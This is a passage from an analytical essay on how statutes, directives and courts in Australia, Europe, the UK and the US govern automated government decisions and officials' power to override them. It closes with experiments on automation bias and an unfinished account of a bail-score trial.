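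Under section 59D, which contains the main limit, the chief executive must publish a "standard operating procedure instrument" before a program may exercise any judgment. The instrument lists particular circumstances and the determination that "must always be made" when they exist. A computer must be able to ascertain each circumstance objectively. Any case that fits none of the listed circumstances goes to a human. In the department's example, the program could immediately approve a claim for a cheap piece of equipment that is on an approved list and consistent with the person's plan.

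In practice, the chief executive exercises the discretion once, by setting a rule in advance for everybody who fits the description, and the software applies it. This is closer to the Finnish scheme than the term "automated discretion" suggests, since both rely on an authority's prior judgment about which cases need no further thought. The word "always" would normally invite a complaint that the chief executive had fettered the discretion. Parliament's express permission presumably weakens that complaint, though the Act also requires the chief executive to take reasonable steps to ensure that a program does only what a human could validly do.

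The program refers people to a human only when their circumstances match nothing on its list, so it misses those who match something on the list but differ in a way that nobody thought to include. These are the people for whom lawmakers left room for judgment. In the home-care case, suppose the authority's instrument assigned level 2 to everyone who can cook and climb the stairs. The applicant truthfully answered yes to both questions, so the program would never refer her.

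### Who can undo an NDIS decision

Only the chief executive can override the program directly. Section 59B(7) allows the chief executive to substitute another decision if satisfied that the program's action was not "correct or preferable", and to backdate it to the day of the original. Section 202(2A) forbids delegating this power. If software decided 600,000 claims a day and got one in a thousand wrong, a chief executive who spent eight hours a day only correcting errors would have 48 seconds for each. The power can realistically be used to repair batches of decisions after somebody has found a fault, but it cannot replace an assessor who notices details in individual cases.

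Merits review is the obvious source of a substitute decision. The department says that all existing rights to merits review and judicial review continue, because the law treats the program's action as the chief executive's own. But the Act does not create a right to merits review where none existed. A person without that right can complain to the agency and hope that the chief executive intervenes.

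Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the University of Technology Sydney, wrote that, to their knowledge, the amendment's open authority to automate discretionary decisions was unprecedented in Australian law. They counted 46 earlier provisions, as of 2024, that let a computer make decisions under an Act. They wanted Parliament generally to prohibit automating discretionary decisions, except those that clearly benefit the person. They also wanted ordinary officers to be able to replace a wrong decision, and noted that a person cannot compel the chief executive even to consider her request.

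Their proposal would give officers a limited power of override. An officer could not substitute a less accurate decision, and would need clear grounds for replacing a favourable decision with an unfavourable one. This resembles a law that allows increases freely but requires evidence for reductions. The proposal still assumes the officer can tell which decision is more accurate, and the break-even condition shows how good she must be at this when most outputs are right.

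Brennan and her co-authors feared that people would lose internal review of automated decisions, because the NDIS statute forbids officials to review their own decisions and the chief executive is deemed to have made all the automated ones. Section 59B(6) seems to answer this objection by lifting the prohibition for the chief executive. Their concern about planning is stronger. The agency intends to calculate people's support from a standard assessment tool, and Brennan and her co-authors cite reports that staff would lose the power to amend the result and could only ask for another assessment with different inputs. An appeal tribunal would also be able only to order a new assessment. The department has not yet opened the new planning provisions to automated decisions, but the minister could do so by instrument. The new plans will begin no earlier than April 2027.

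Other safeguards inform people without changing their results. Any notice the law already requires must mention the program. The agency must also list on its website the provisions it has automated. Its annual report must describe the kinds of substituted decisions and the kinds of errors, though apparently not how many. The House of Representatives added a duty to publish details at least seven days before certain automated arrangements start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The later Senate amendments, set out in the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), did not change the automation provisions.

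If the chief executive breaches the duty to take reasonable steps to keep the program lawful, or the agency omits the program from a notice, that failure does not itself invalidate the decision. The department's reason is that doubt about thousands of daily decisions could interrupt payments on which people depend. This concern is fair for payments already made, but much less persuasive for refused claims, because invalidating a refusal would not interrupt anyone's payments.

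The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, investigates complaints about federal agencies, and his office finalised 1,733 about the NDIS agency in 2024–25. Anderson (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, welcomed the safeguards but told the Senate committee that legislated requirements alone could not guarantee fair, reasonable and lawful administration. He thought the chief executive's power to substitute decisions would help to repair errors but would not relieve the agency of its duty to get the process right at the start. He also said his office regularly finds agencies that have had record-keeping duties for years and still keep poor records. He was writing about payment records, but agencies could easily fail to meet a duty to oversee software in the same way.

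### Drafting advice and a rival bill

Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel drafts the federal government's bills. Its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), last updated on 5 March, advises agencies that a system needs express authority in legislation to make decisions under an Act. The office also expects the provision to include safeguards and to name, by position, the person who bears ultimate responsibility. It distinguishes decisions based on objective criteria from those that need judgment, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person", and advises agencies to consult the Attorney-General's Department before automating the second kind.

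The NDIS provisions follow most of this advice by giving express authority and making the chief executive responsible. But the guidance also warns agencies that Senate committees will look for systems that fetter a discretion by "inflexibly applying predetermined criteria", and the purpose of the operating procedure is to apply predetermined criteria. The guidance is neither law nor official policy, so the government was free to decide that publishing the criteria was enough protection.

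A bill from Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, takes a different approach. It reached Parliament on 7 September 2026. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a single standard for all federal agencies, with mandatory human oversight and override for high-risk decisions and a fast right to review. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that the bill would carry out two recommendations of the Royal Commission on Robodebt, an automated debt recovery scheme that the commission found unlawful. Chaney's main example was aged care, where for most of a year officials could not override an algorithm's result. She accepts that automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently than people.

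Her bill would also create a public register of automated systems, supervised by the Ombudsman. Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) gives as one reason a recent study in which only four of 23 agencies disclosed on their websites that they used automated decisions. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* attributes the study to the federal privacy regulator and describes the 23 as agencies authorised to use the technology, so some of the other 19 may not have been using it. A register would show which agencies were.

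The two Australian texts differ on who should hold the power to override. Chaney's bill would require that power in every high-risk system, while the NDIS Act reserves it for one person. Private members' bills rarely pass without government support, so for now Chaney's is mainly useful as a detailed alternative.

### Text that the executive can rewrite

Since 2019, Canada has regulated human involvement in automated decisions through a directive rather than a statute. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, and binds federal departments. Each department rates the likely impact of its own systems on a four-level scale, and this rating determines whether a human must be involved. In the 2021 version, decisions at the two higher levels needed "specific human intervention points", and a human had to make the final decision. At the two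 lower levels, software could decide alone.

Governments can issue or weaken directives quickly. Canada's Treasury Board has revised its Directive on Automated Decision-Making several times, whereas England and Wales still have no general statute on automated public decisions. In March 2024 the US Office of Management and Budget, which directs federal agencies on behalf of the president, issued memorandum M-24-10, requiring agencies, where practicable, to let people opt out of certain AI decisions in favour of a human. Memorandum M-25-21 replaced it in April 2025 under a new president. It kept human oversight and appeals for "high-impact" uses but dropped the opt-out, without a vote in Congress.

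The contrast with statutes is a matter of degree, because modern statutes leave much of their content for others to fill in.

| Text | Who can change it | What the legislature can do |
|---|---|---|
| NDIS Act, sections 59B to 59E | Parliament | Pass or reject the change |
| List of further NDIS provisions open to automation | Minister | Disallow it |
| NDIS operating procedure | Chief executive, after seven days' publication | Legislate afresh |
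| Safeguards in the UK scheme | Secretary of State, by regulation | Reject the regulations |
| Canada's directive | Treasury Board | Legislate afresh |
| US memorandum | Office of Management and Budget | Legislate afresh |

An NDIS participant has to read the operating procedure to find out whether a person will look at her claim. The chief executive can rewrite that procedure about as freely as an American official can rewrite a memorandum, and Parliament cannot disallow it. The statute does secure a few things that a directive could not, including the duty to publish and the limit to objective circumstances. A court can also enforce a statute directly, whereas a decision is not usually unlawful just because it breaches an internal directive.

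### Green's objection to oversight clauses

Most of these texts rest on the belief that a person with the power to override an algorithm will use it well. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined that belief in 41 documents from around the world: 23 enacted or proposed laws, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings about American risk-assessment tools in criminal justice and child welfare. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision.

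He sorted the documents by the principle each one emphasised. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as GDPR Article 22 does, and twelve of these expressly give people a right to human intervention. Fourteen stress human discretion, including Canada's directive and all ten documents on American risk tools. Promoters of those tools often said that judges and social workers remained free to disagree with them. The other seven require oversight to be "meaningful", which usually implies that the overseer can depart from the output, understands how the system works and considers all the relevant information.

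Green first argues that people cannot do what these policies require of them. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions leave out the many systems that already have a human at the final step, and an agency can avoid the restrictions by adding someone to sign off. A right to human intervention after a decision puts the burden on people already harmed, many of whom lack the means to use it. He reads the experimental evidence as showing that officials with discretion tend to follow wrong outputs and override right ones. None of the policies that call for "meaningful" oversight defines it precisely enough to tell whether a given arrangement qualifies.

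His second criticism is that, by putting a human formally in charge, the clauses let an agency adopt a faulty or contested algorithm that it could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who failed to catch it. The assessor with six minutes per file would be held responsible for a form that she did not design and could not change.

Green would therefore shift the main check to the institution, before the algorithm is used. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the task at all, with evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. Human oversight could not justify using an algorithm that violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy. The agency would then have to publish its justification, and could use the algorithm only after democratic public review and approval of the proposal.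 Chaney (2026), in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat*, asks for a milder measure, a risk assessment before an agency deploys a system.

### Why keep the clauses

Approval in advance would catch some faults that no assessor could. A reviewer who asked how the home-care form dealt with informal help might have found the missing box before it affected anyone, but only if she had thought of neighbours. Once the system is running, somebody needs the authority to act on faults the reviewers missed, and Green himself rejects relying on the algorithm without human oversight.

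His evidence also applies more strongly to unlimited overrides than to those a legislature has limited to error-prone cases. Removing the power to override means accepting every output. In the earlier example, that was the most harmful arrangement once wrong outputs that were left in place counted three times as much as correct outputs that were wrongly changed.

An override clause also makes hidden discretion visible, because a lawful override leaves a record of the reason for it. That record is part of the reason to have such a clause, though legislators usually defend the clause on other grounds.

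Institutional approval also has problems. The agency writes its own justification, and members of the public may lack the time or expertise to contest it. Without a pilot, it is hard to show that officials override well before the system is in use. An approval also describes the tool and the staff at the time it is granted, but error rates and habits change. Requiring both checks would therefore be better than relying on approval alone. Where a legislature will fund only one, Green's approval check deserves priority for systems whose outputs staff cannot realistically assess, such as a prediction from hundreds of variables. An override clause makes more sense when the assessor has seen the flat.

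### What fixed text can do

Rules written in advance give the most **predictability** when they name circumstances and outcomes. A reader of the NDIS operating procedure can work out what will happen to a routine claim, which would not be possible if each officer decided what was sufficient. Most of the other provisions use an open standard at the decisive point. The UK scheme depends on whether involvement is "meaningful", and the Australian minister considers what is "appropriate". In Kaplow's terms, the legislature has left a regulator or judge to supply part of the content later. Until then, an authority cannot be sure whether its assessors count as deciding anything.

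Accountability improves when a statute names somebody who must answer for the decision, as the NDIS Act does, but the gain is limited. A chief executive whom the law treats as having personally decided hundreds of thousands of claims can answer to Parliament for the program, but probably cannot tell one participant why her claim failed. Narrow duties help her more. A German court can ask whether the authority considered the neighbour's departure after the applicant mentioned it, which is easier to prove or disprove than whether oversight was "meaningful". The duty also needs consequences, because where a statute keeps decisions valid despite a breach, the applicant needs some other legal error to win.

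Statutes and directives are weakest on **responsiveness**, because drafters cannot list facts they have not foreseen. The clauses that cope best send unlisted facts to a person who has the power to act on them, as the German tax return does with its free-text field and Finnish law does by letting an official assess part of a case. To add a similar field, the home-care authority would need one more box on its form and some staff time to read the answers. The field would help only if the applicant realised that her neighbour's move was worth mentioning.

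## What courts have decided

Even if the authority never adds that field, the applicant can ask a judge whether it acted lawfully in accepting level 2. Judges in Britain, the United States, Australia and continental Europe have answered parts of that question, mostly by applying law that predates the software.

### Staying willing to depart

The leading English case on fettering is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, reported in 1971. A 1966 statute let the Board of Trade pay grants towards new industrial equipment, and the Board's policy was to pay nothing for items costing less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each and got no grant. The House of Lords ruled against the company. Lord Reid accepted that a body with many similar applications may develop a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as it is "always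 willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The officials had listened to the company, so they could lawfully keep to their policy.

By the same reasoning, a care authority may follow its software in almost every case, but its officials may not refuse to hear about the neighbour. The doctrine applies only where the law gives someone discretion. If a valid regulation makes the score final, the assessor has no discretion to fetter, and the applicant would have to challenge the regulation itself.

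*Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970) is a closer parallel to a computer's recommendation. The housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on good farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect taken the decision. Kazim and Tomlinson cite the case in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023), where they suggest that an official who follows an automated prompt without reflection may be fettering her discretion. They also note that the courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias.

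English judges have become more favourable to consistent policies. According to *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), the Supreme Court has held that a person sometimes has a right to a decision under the policy the state has adopted. Officials who want to depart from a policy that favours her may have to let her make representations first. If a care authority's published policy is to follow the score, an assessor may therefore have to hear the applicant before lowering a computed level, but need not do so before raising it.

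The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of a risk score in sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge had a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated Loomis a high risk. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because the formula was secret, and that a score built on data about groups denied him an individual sentence.

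The court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use such scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. They must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a score must carry a written warning that mentions the secrecy of the formula and doubts about how the tool classifies minority offenders.

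These conditions leave the judge free to override, but they are hard to enforce. Loomis's judge mentioned the score when he explained the sentence, but later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Nobody can test such a statement in a single case, because reading "high risk" may change how a judge sees the rest of the file, including the factors he then lists as independent.

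### A letter that nobody had decided to send

The law on fettering presupposes that somebody made a decision, however badly. In December 2014 the Australian Taxation Office wrote to a Mr Pintarich, who owed it tax and interest. It offered to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it said included interest. After he paid, the office told him that the letter had been a mistake and he still owed interest. An official had entered information into a system that produced letters from a template, and had not checked the text before the letter was sent.

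In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three appeal judges in the Federal Court ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion, and that no official had reached a conclusion about waiving the interest. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the legal idea of a decision had to reflect how technology has changed decision-making, and that an authority should not be able to disown something it had issued in the form of a decision.

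The majority's view lets an agency disregard a favourable output without justifying an override, because in law there was nothing to override. It could also hurt people who receive an automated refusal, since some statutes allow courts to review only a "decision". Legislators can prevent both results by treating the computer's action as an official's own, as Australia's NDIS Act now does. Where a statute is silent, Sales expects English courts to face the same question.

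### When relying on a score counts as automation

A bank clerk or benefits officer may formally decide a case that software has in practice already settled. A bank refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied her score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It told her the score and outlined its method but kept secret how it weighted each factor, arguing that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. On that view, she could not get an explanation from anyone, because the bank had not calculated the score and could not explain it.

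The EU's Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument in December 2023. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases.

This test depends on how people use the score in practice, so a formal power to override does not take the process outside Article 22. The judges set no threshold for "strongly", and they were considering a company that sells scores to others. Their reasoning should apply to a tax office that sends fraud scores to a benefits agency. It applies less clearly to a care authority that uses its own form, although that authority cannot blame anyone else for the score.

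The test also makes the override rate useful as evidence. If assessors override only one score in five hundred, a claimant can argue that the authority draws strongly on the software. An authority that wants to avoid Article 22 therefore has a reason to override some scores, whether or not this corrects any errors. British courts need not follow the judgment, and the newer UK scheme depends instead on whether a human was meaningfully involved.

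### Inquiring into the tool

An assessor can be entirely free to override the software without knowing how often it is wrong. A duty in English law that may apply here comes from a dispute about schools in Tameside. The council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select their pupils, with comprehensive schools. After a local election, a new council decided to keep the grammar schools, and so had to select pupils quickly. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the new plan unreasonable and ordered the council to return to the earlier one.

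The House of Lords held the order unlawful in 1976. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) reports that Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead at all. The minister knew of the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

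Later judges left it mainly to the authority to decide what to ask under this "Tameside duty" and how far to pursue it. They intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, which is the ordinary test of irrationality, known as the *Wednesbury* standard. They do not intervene merely because another inquiry would have been sensible. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* adds that information emerging after the decision does not count unless the decision-maker should already have known it. So if an audit next year found that the home-care software underrates people who live alone, that finding alone would not make this year's decisions unlawful.

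Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, argues that the duty should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision. According to Huq, Craig doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is sufficient and suggests more searching review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq would keep the existing standard. He thinks it already adapts, because the more an authority relies on a tool's recommendation, the more a rational decision depends on whether the tool is suitable and reliable.

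The two would probably agree about an authority that bought its software without asking anything, but they could disagree about one that asked a little. For example, the care authority might have read the vendor's report of 90% overall accuracy but never asked for the figure for people living alone. On the *Wednesbury* standard, a judge asks whether any reasonable authority could have stopped there, and may well answer yes. On a more searching standard, she could decide for herself whether the inquiry was adequate, given that a mistake leaves a frail person without help. Huq's approach is easier to adopt because it needs no change in the law, but it leaves authorities that make a token inquiry fairly safe from challenge.

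A statute can make the duty stricter. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered live facial recognition under the Equality Act, which requires public bodies to have due regard to equality. The judges found that the police force had breached this duty because it had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. They did not need to find that the software was biased. The manufacturer treated details of its training data as commercially confidential, which the judges said might be understandable but did not relieve the force of its own duty.

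### Software as an unannounced rule

In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgment to decide how much home care disabled residents needed. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) reports that the algorithm cut the care of an amputee because he had no "foot problems". Some severely disabled people spent hours alone without food, medicine or access to a toilet.

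In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld an order that stopped the department from using a new algorithm while the case continued. American agencies usually have to announce a binding rule in advance and let the public comment. The judges found it substantially likely that the department had not given proper notice of the algorithm, so they did not have to decide whether it was any good.

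This was a powerful remedy with a narrow basis, because a department can adopt the same algorithm again if it gives proper notice. Notice still has some practical value, since disabled people and their carers might have pointed out during a consultation that an amputee should not get less help because he has no foot problems.

A software update can have the same effect as a new rule. Talbert (2026) explains in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that American courts look at whether an agency's action binds officials in practice, even without an explicit command. His example is the immigration service's risk tool, which the agency changed so that it could no longer recommend release. Agencies can argue that a tool merely organises work, since the law exempts rules of internal procedure. That argument is persuasive when the software sets the order of screens, but much weaker when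 it no longer offers a lawful outcome.

### Conditions for full automation

After a 2015 school reform, Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to posts around the country. Some were sent far from home and complained that the system had disregarded their preferences in a way nobody could explain. In 2018 the regional administrative court in Rome held that software could never replace an official's own judgment.

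The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, disagreed in April 2019. It welcomed automation for large, standardised procedures that involve no discretion, because software could make them faster and more impartial. The teachers still won because nobody could find out how the algorithm had reached its results. The judges treated the algorithm as a legal rule in mathematical form, so an authority must be able to restate it in terms a citizen can understand, and a judge must be able to review it in full.

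In further cases about teachers that December, the Council of State saw no reason to limit algorithms to decisions without discretion. It set three conditions. People must be able to know how the algorithm works, the algorithm must not discriminate, and the process must include a person who can check, confirm or refute the automated result. By contrast, Germany's section 35a does not let authorities automate decisions that involve discretion.

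The Council of State's judgment approves automation, but the human contribution restores a power to override automated decisions. It is debatable whether a person must review every case before the decision takes effect. If so, the Council has approved only decision support. If a person only has to be able to intervene when a teacher objects, the arrangement is closer to the Finnish right to ask for reconsideration.

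### The cancelled humanities grants

An American court recently had to rule on whose decision it is when officials adopt a chatbot's answers. In April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research and public projects. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes how two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, chose which grants to end.

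Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities had already rated grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) then pasted short descriptions of the grants they had not flagged into ChatGPT. He asked whether each related "at all to DEI" and requested an answer of fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) gives another example, a whaling museum that had promised an "inclusive" experience.

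By statute, the NEH's chair makes grants with the advice of an expert council. Only the acting chair, Michael McDonald, had lawful power to override the list, and nobody told him that the reasons on it came from ChatGPT. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare projects whose stated reason showed no link to DEI, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh refused, and DOGE then sent out termination notices with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

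On 7 May 2026 McMahon, a federal trial judge in New York, ruled for the grantees in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. She held that terminating their grants violated the First Amendment, because it discriminated by viewpoint, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. She also held that DOGE had no statutory authority to end the grants.

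The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" (WTOP News, *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*, 2026). DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers, so for constitutional purposes the classifications were the government's own. McMahon did not accept a defence like the one in Pintarich, where the tax office was not bound by a computer-generated letter because no official had reached the conclusion it expressed.

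Attribution was unusually easy in this case because the officials had typed the forbidden criterion into the prompt. Ascher observes that such open evidence of motive is extremely rare. A court would find it harder to attribute a criterion to an authority that bought a score whose weights none of its staff had seen, although the same reasoning suggests that whoever chose the tool is responsible for the criterion.

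The plaintiffs had complained that nobody considered the grants individually, but McMahon's ruling rested on viewpoint discrimination, unequal treatment and lack of authority. None of these grounds would obviously apply if the chair himself had used ChatGPT to find grantees with overdue reports and had cancelled their grants without checking. ChatGPT also did not select all the grants, since the final lists combined its answers with the staff's ratings.

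According to the ACLS, one of the plaintiffs, the government appealed on 6 July 2026 and has to comply with the ruling while the appeal is pending.

### Who sues, and how long it takes

The humanities grantees had advantages that few benefit claimants share. The plaintiffs included three scholarly associations and the Authors Guild, which represents more than 14,000 writers. The court let the case proceed as a class action for all the roughly 1,400 grantees, the Authors Guild reported. But the judge dismissed some of the associations' claims because the associations lacked standing, meaning a sufficient legal stake of their own, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. In Arkansas, people who could not get out of bed without help depended on a legal aid lawyer who was willing to challenge an algorithm.

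| Case | Disputed act | Ruling | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEH grants | Terminations, April 2025 | May 2026, under appeal | 13 months |
| *Ledgerwood* | New algorithm, 2016 | November 2017, interim | Under 2 years |
| *Loomis* | Sentence, 2013 | July 2016 | About 3 years |
| *Pintarich* | Letter, December 2014 | May 2018 | Nearly 3½ years |
| Italian teachers | Assignments, 2015 | April 2019 | Over 3 years |
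| SCHUFA | Refusal to explain the score, 2018 | December 2023 | About 5 years |

These cases became well known partly because they reached a high court, so they probably took longer than most. But even thirteen months can be too long. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, had a $60,000 grant for a year's leave to write a book. That year ended on 30 April 2026, a week before the judgment.

Interim orders can shorten the wait. The court granted one to the Authors Guild's side in summer 2025, but the judge believed that a different court had to order the government to pay out the grants. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, her final judgment requires the government to withdraw the termination letters but does not require it to pay the money immediately.

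### What judges can find out

Some judges have said that their lack of technical expertise is a problem. In *Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and received few answers. The majority had refused to let the company that made COMPAS file a brief.

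Court procedure can make up for some of this. In the Arkansas litigation, officials and their partners admitted under cross-examination that they had missed errors the claimants found, and that they often lacked the expertise to detect them. Nobody had to read the code to draw conclusions from these admissions. In the NEH case, the court found the government's official record incomplete and in December 2025 ordered the government to hand over internal DOGE data, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Fox and Cavanaugh also testified under oath.

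English judicial review normally has no live witnesses and no general disclosure of documents. It relies on a duty of candour, under which the authority must explain all the relevant facts to the court. This duty is of little use if the authority doesn't know how its own system works. Sales thinks that courts will have to admit more expert evidence and may have to let experts be cross-examined, which would make a quick and fairly cheap procedure slower and more expensive. He also says it is unsettled whether a claimant must prove that the whole system is flawed or only that it went wrong in her case. A home-care applicant could perhaps prove an error in her own case with a photograph of the form, but she would need data about thousands of other people to prove that the whole system is flawed.

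Software can also determine what a judge gets to read. Examiners who make the first decision on disability claims for the US Social Security Administration must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). The program leads them screen by screen through five steps set by regulation and turns their answers into a standard explanation, which goes into the file that judges later review. Talbert reports that with version 9.0 the agency reconfigured eCAT so that examiners could no longer inadvertently use one particular rule to direct a decision, but the agency did not amend the regulation.

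The agency may simply have been preventing a common mistake. Talbert worries that a judge who reads such a file sees only that the examiner did not reason in a certain way, and cannot tell that the program had ruled that reasoning out. The home-care form has the same effect, because it has no box for neighbours and so the file gives a judge no reason to ask about them.

He proposes that agencies disclose how such a tool structures decisions if it meets three conditions: officials are required to use it in decisions about benefits, liberty or similar interests; it closes off lawful lines of reasoning across many cases; and its output enters the record that courts review. He says agencies should then consider whether major changes to the tool need public notice and comment. He admits that the argument is more novel for eCAT than for a tool that no longer offers one of the possible outcomes.

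Merits review reduces eCAT's influence over the record. A claimant who keeps appealing normally gets a fresh hearing before an administrative law judge, who takes new evidence and writes a separate decision before the case reaches any federal court. An English care applicant who went straight to judicial review would have no such hearing. In either country, claimants who give up after the first refusal have only the explanation that the software helped to write.

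### How far one judgment reaches

A successful claim can change more than the claimant's own case. McMahon's order covers every grantee in the class. The SCHUFA judgment binds courts throughout the EU. A 2018 constitutional ruling in Poland helped end a national tool for profiling unemployed people. In 2023, Italy's legislature put the Council of State's three conditions into the country's public procurement code.

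The benefit of a judgment depends heavily on how early it comes. Suppose that the missing box for neighbours causes 300 wrong decisions a year and that the authority will replace the form after six years anyway. If assessors may override from the start and catch 40% of these errors, they correct 120 a year, or 720 in all. If assessors may not override but a court orders a new box after two years, the order prevents 1,200 errors. The court prevents more errors than the assessors correct as long as it rules within about 3.6 years. This comparison doesn't subtract any correct scores that the assessors change to wrong ones, which would favour the court further.

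Several of the cases in the table took about that long or longer. The 600 people who got wrong decisions from the form in the first two years would also not benefit from the new box unless somebody reopened their cases. A class action can do that, as the NEH ruling did for the grantees, but when one person brings an English judicial review, the court usually quashes only the decision in her case. The others would have to learn of the ruling and ask the authority to reconsider, and by then the three-month limit for bringing their own claims would probably have passed.

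## Experiments with officials who can override

An assessor with the power to override could have helped some of those 600 people on the day she met them, if she noticed the score was wrong. Researchers study how people use this power by randomly varying what those people see before they decide, using invented cases in surveys and real cases in field trials.

### Following the computer or following a hunch

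Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants read a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers randomly attributed the prediction to an algorithm or to a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

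The second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This is selective adherence, which means following an output that fits one's existing beliefs or stereotypes and disregarding one that does not.

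The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They again showed no automation bias, but this time there was no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it, because every participant had lived through the scandal. Civil servants may also have recognised what the question was about and answered accordingly, or the earlier finding may have been partly due to chance.

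The finding on automation bias is narrow because the design compares trust in algorithms with trust in experts. If people trust both too much to the same degree, the experiment will show no difference, even though both groups let wrong predictions stand. The comparison is useful to a care authority that wants to replace a senior colleague's advice with a score, but it doesn't measure how often assessors will accept a score contradicted by evidence such as the scorched pan.

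Police officers seem to use advice mainly to confirm their own views. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) compared automation bias with confirmation bias, the tendency to stick with a conclusion one already prefers. They gave Dutch officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system and found that officers trusted and followed the ones that matched their professional intuition. Explaining a recommendation did not increase their trust in it. Officers who behave this way will reject some bad recommendations, but also the good ones that could have corrected their own mistakes.

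Experiments on the public may exaggerate how readily trained officials defer to a computer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with a similar sample of the public, and reports that the cadets had better-calibrated views of AI and were less susceptible to automation bias. However, people aren't randomly assigned to be cadets, so the difference may reflect who applies to West Point as much as the training. The cadets were also judging military situations, which have little in common with decisions in a benefits office.

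### A bail judge with and without a score

Survey participants know that no teacher's career depends on their answers, but a trial that Imai and co-authors ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, involved real defendants. They first described it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). At the first hearing after an arrest, a judge either releases the person on a signed promise to return (a signature bond) or requires cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge may accept, modify or ignore.

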